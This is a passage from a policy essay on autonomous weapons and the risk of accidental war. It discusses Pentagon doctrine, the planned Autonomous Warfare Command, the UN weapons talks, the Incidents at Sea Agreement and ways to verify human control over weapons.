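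These limits are sensible, but they don't put a number on "minimise", so officials decide case by case how many wrong shots are acceptable. The definition also leaves out inadvertent escalation, in which a ship hits the target its captain intended but escalates the conflict unintentionally.

### New doctrine and an overdue directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without telling the public. Bloomberg News reviewed the unclassified but unreleased document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a change from systems in which a person starts each action (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). The chapter adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

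The rest of the doctrine is more cautious. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever software they use, and they must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing data from several platforms. This would help only if the platforms had observed the target separately.

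A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, because its new chapter describes future systems. But the official didn't explain which decisions count as critical.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, to reflect AI's growing abilities. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the memorandum's call for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. No new directive appears to have been publicly reported by early December. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since the public learned about April's targeting doctrine two months late.

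*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the existing definitions need an update. The exemption for defensive systems probably matters more for preventing accidents than the definitions do.

The current directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. If the directive had already banned such weapons, Hegseth could have given those assurances without conceding anything.

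### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would supply drones and robots across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It is still only a plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

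Vincent writes that a new command requires authorisation by law. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation.

The mission statement Vincent quotes covers rapid production, adaptation and low cost, but not accidents or escalation. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons. But a larger fleet will meet a rival's forces more often, so accidents could increase even if each drone makes fewer mistakes. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests, so the organisation that wants the weapons would also judge them.

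MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth also said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Adaptation is valuable in a war, but it is a drawback in a crisis, because a rival's earlier observations of how American drones behave may no longer hold.

### The British debate

British defence officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

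Britain's policy, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Officials could require much less human involvement in practice without changing that wording.

The official's argument is strongest when a response is needed within seconds, but armed forces already let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. In Ukraine, the pressure to automate comes more from jamming. A drone that loses its link to the pilot must either select its own target or abandon the attack, and an armed force that always requires it to abandon the attack will waste many drones.

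Letting a patrolling drone select targets once it is jammed would be dangerous before a war has started, however, because rivals jam each other even when they are not shooting. A state that jams the drone's radio link, perhaps only to make it go home, would instead release it from human control. A government could reduce this danger by letting jammed drones select targets only in wartime and making them return to base at other times.

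### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed a report containing elements of a possible instrument, which could be a treaty or something weaker. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a step towards talks on a treaty. The chair said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. A warship's defences would therefore seem to count if they had a fully automatic setting, even if the crew rarely used it. A weapon sent against a particular formation that officers had identified would be treated differently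 from one sent to find any target of a certain class.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would ban the use of such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should restrict target types, duration, area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly through learning.

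Diplomats weakened parts of the text over the following months. By July, the text no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted that limit back, along with a ban on weapons that target people. At a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own form of human control.

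Even a stronger text would have only partly addressed accidental war. The December draft is based on the law of armed conflict, which mainly protects civilians and restricts how people fight. It has no procedure for two governments to follow after one's software shoots down the other's fighter in peacetime. The limit on the number of engagements would help both to protect civilians and to prevent accidental war.

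The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which was supposed to decide the next steps, ended early on 21 November without agreeing to the formal treaty negotiations that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

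The parties agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that the expert group may recommend whether it should be legally binding. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes a campaigner who called this "pushing the can down the road". That is a little harsh, since the group now has to develop an instrument, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

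The supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments produced strong bans this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might protect many civilians, but it would do little about an accident between the American and Chinese navies unless both countries joined.

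### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Ships and aircraft from the two navies had been harassing each other for years, and either government might have mistaken a reckless manoeuvre for the start of an attack. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for these encounters but didn't limit the size or armament of either fleet.

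The agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Pilots must take care when approaching ships and may not simulate attacks on them. Each side gives several days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review complaints.

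American officials credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with a large fall in serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies. The two sides kept holding yearly meetings under it even as relations worsened in the early 1980s. The evidence for its effect isn't conclusive, because relations were generally improving when it was signed. It also didn't prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where Moscow disputed their right to sail. In 2016, Russian aircraft made passes over USS Donald Cook that looked a lot like the mock attacks the agreement forbids.

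It probably helped that a captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules, for example by looking at where its guns were pointed. The two navies also handled complaints between themselves, which let them discuss dangerous conduct without turning every case into a public quarrel.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

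Some of the 1972 rules would be easy to apply to uncrewed boats, which can keep their distance and avoid aiming guns. Others assume a captain on board who can answer the radio and explain a strange turn. A new agreement would need to specify who replies on behalf of an uncrewed craft, how quickly they must reply, and what the other side may do if nobody does. Without such terms, a ship's crew hailing a silent drone would be in the same position as a crew hailing an airliner whose radio is on the wrong frequency.

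### Promises by leaders and crisis channels

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The promise was easy to make, and it is useful because it sets a public standard that a government would be embarrassed to abandon.

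The leaders' promise covers very little of the path to an accidental war, though. It does not mention the warning systems that inform the decision to launch, or conventional air defences. A president could personally decide to launch on the basis of a false report generated by software and still keep the promise.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, and another 60 countries have endorsed it. The declaration isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia was among its early supporters. It therefore has little value so far for preventing accidents between the United States and either country.

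In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. This could be more useful than another statement of principle. American officials who planned to board a Chinese ship that spring could have used such a channel to ask Beijing about the cargo first, though they might not have believed the answer.

A communication channel between governments works only if someone answers. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials may have good reasons to wait, such as not knowing what happened or needing approval from superiors, but a caller who gets no answer can easily take it as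 a sign of guilt. The two governments could agree in advance that an officer will answer within minutes, even if only to say that they have no information yet.

### Why a rival can't easily check

If two navies promise that a person will approve every shot, neither can tell from watching a missile leave the other's destroyer whether a captain approved it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in an attack.

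The timing of a shot can be evidence that software decided to fire, but not that a person did. If a ship fires half a second after an aircraft crosses a line, software almost certainly made the decision. If it fires after forty seconds, a person may have approved the shot, or a programmer may have added a delay. Hardware evidence has the same limitation. A drone without a radio antenna can't be under remote control, as investigators argued about the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone with an antenna may still choose its own targets.

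Inspectors could examine the software, but few states would let them. The code would show when a weapon fires and what causes it to make errors, which an opponent could use to defeat it. Before the expert group adopted its report in September, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Many governments that support arms control would probably refuse to share them too.

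Software is also easy to change. If ten of a navy's 100 ships carry a forbidden launcher welded to the deck, inspectors who board five ships at random have a 42% chance of finding at least one. If the violation is a software setting instead, the crew can switch it off before the inspectors board, and the chance drops to nearly zero.

Inspectors who have approved a version of a ship's missile software could use a cryptographic hash to check later that it has not changed, without reading the code again. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a program, and in practice any change to the program produces a different value. Inspectors would still have to trust the machine that calculates the hash and be sure the ship had no second computer that could fire the missiles. Comparing hashes also would not show whether the officer who presses the button has looked at the radar.

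Even without inspections, states may keep some promises because breaking them would be foolish. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has little reason to let software launch them, so its rival can believe its promise to keep a person in charge. This reasoning is less reassuring for air defences, where states have a stronger reason to automate because automatic fire can save a ship.

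### What a rival can see

States can avoid much of the verification problem by making rules about conduct. Two navies might agree to keep armed drones at least 20 nautical miles from each other's warships unless they notify the other side first. Each navy could check this by radar, whatever software the drones run. A drone flying at 120 knots would take ten minutes to cover that distance, which is enough time for a radio call between the ships. A rule against aiming fire-control radars at the other side's aircraft would be just as easy to monitor.

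Publishing a distance gives a hostile state a line to approach. This matters less if crossing the line triggers a radio call rather than a shot, because an opponent who tests it learns only how quickly the other ship calls.

Markings and radio beacons could help crews tell uncrewed craft from piloted ones. But a beacon can't prove whether a person is controlling a drone, and both sides would probably switch their beacons off once fighting began.

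Advance notice works for tests and exercises but is impossible for accidents. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement left out cruise missiles like the one India launched by accident in 2022. A more useful rule would require a call within minutes of any unintended launch. The Indian missile landed so soon that even a prompt call might not have come first, but the call could have reached Islamabad while Pakistan's generals were still deciding what to do.

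A government that receives such a call has to decide whether to believe it, and good records would help. Each ship could save its radar tracks and firing commands, calculate a hash of the file every hour and send only the hash to the rival, which would learn nothing about the ship's tactics from it. After an accident, the ship's government could hand over the file for that hour, and the rival could check that it matched the hash it already held. This would expose any changes made to the file after the hash was sent, but not a planned attack made to look like an accident, because the attacker could prepare the false data beforehand.
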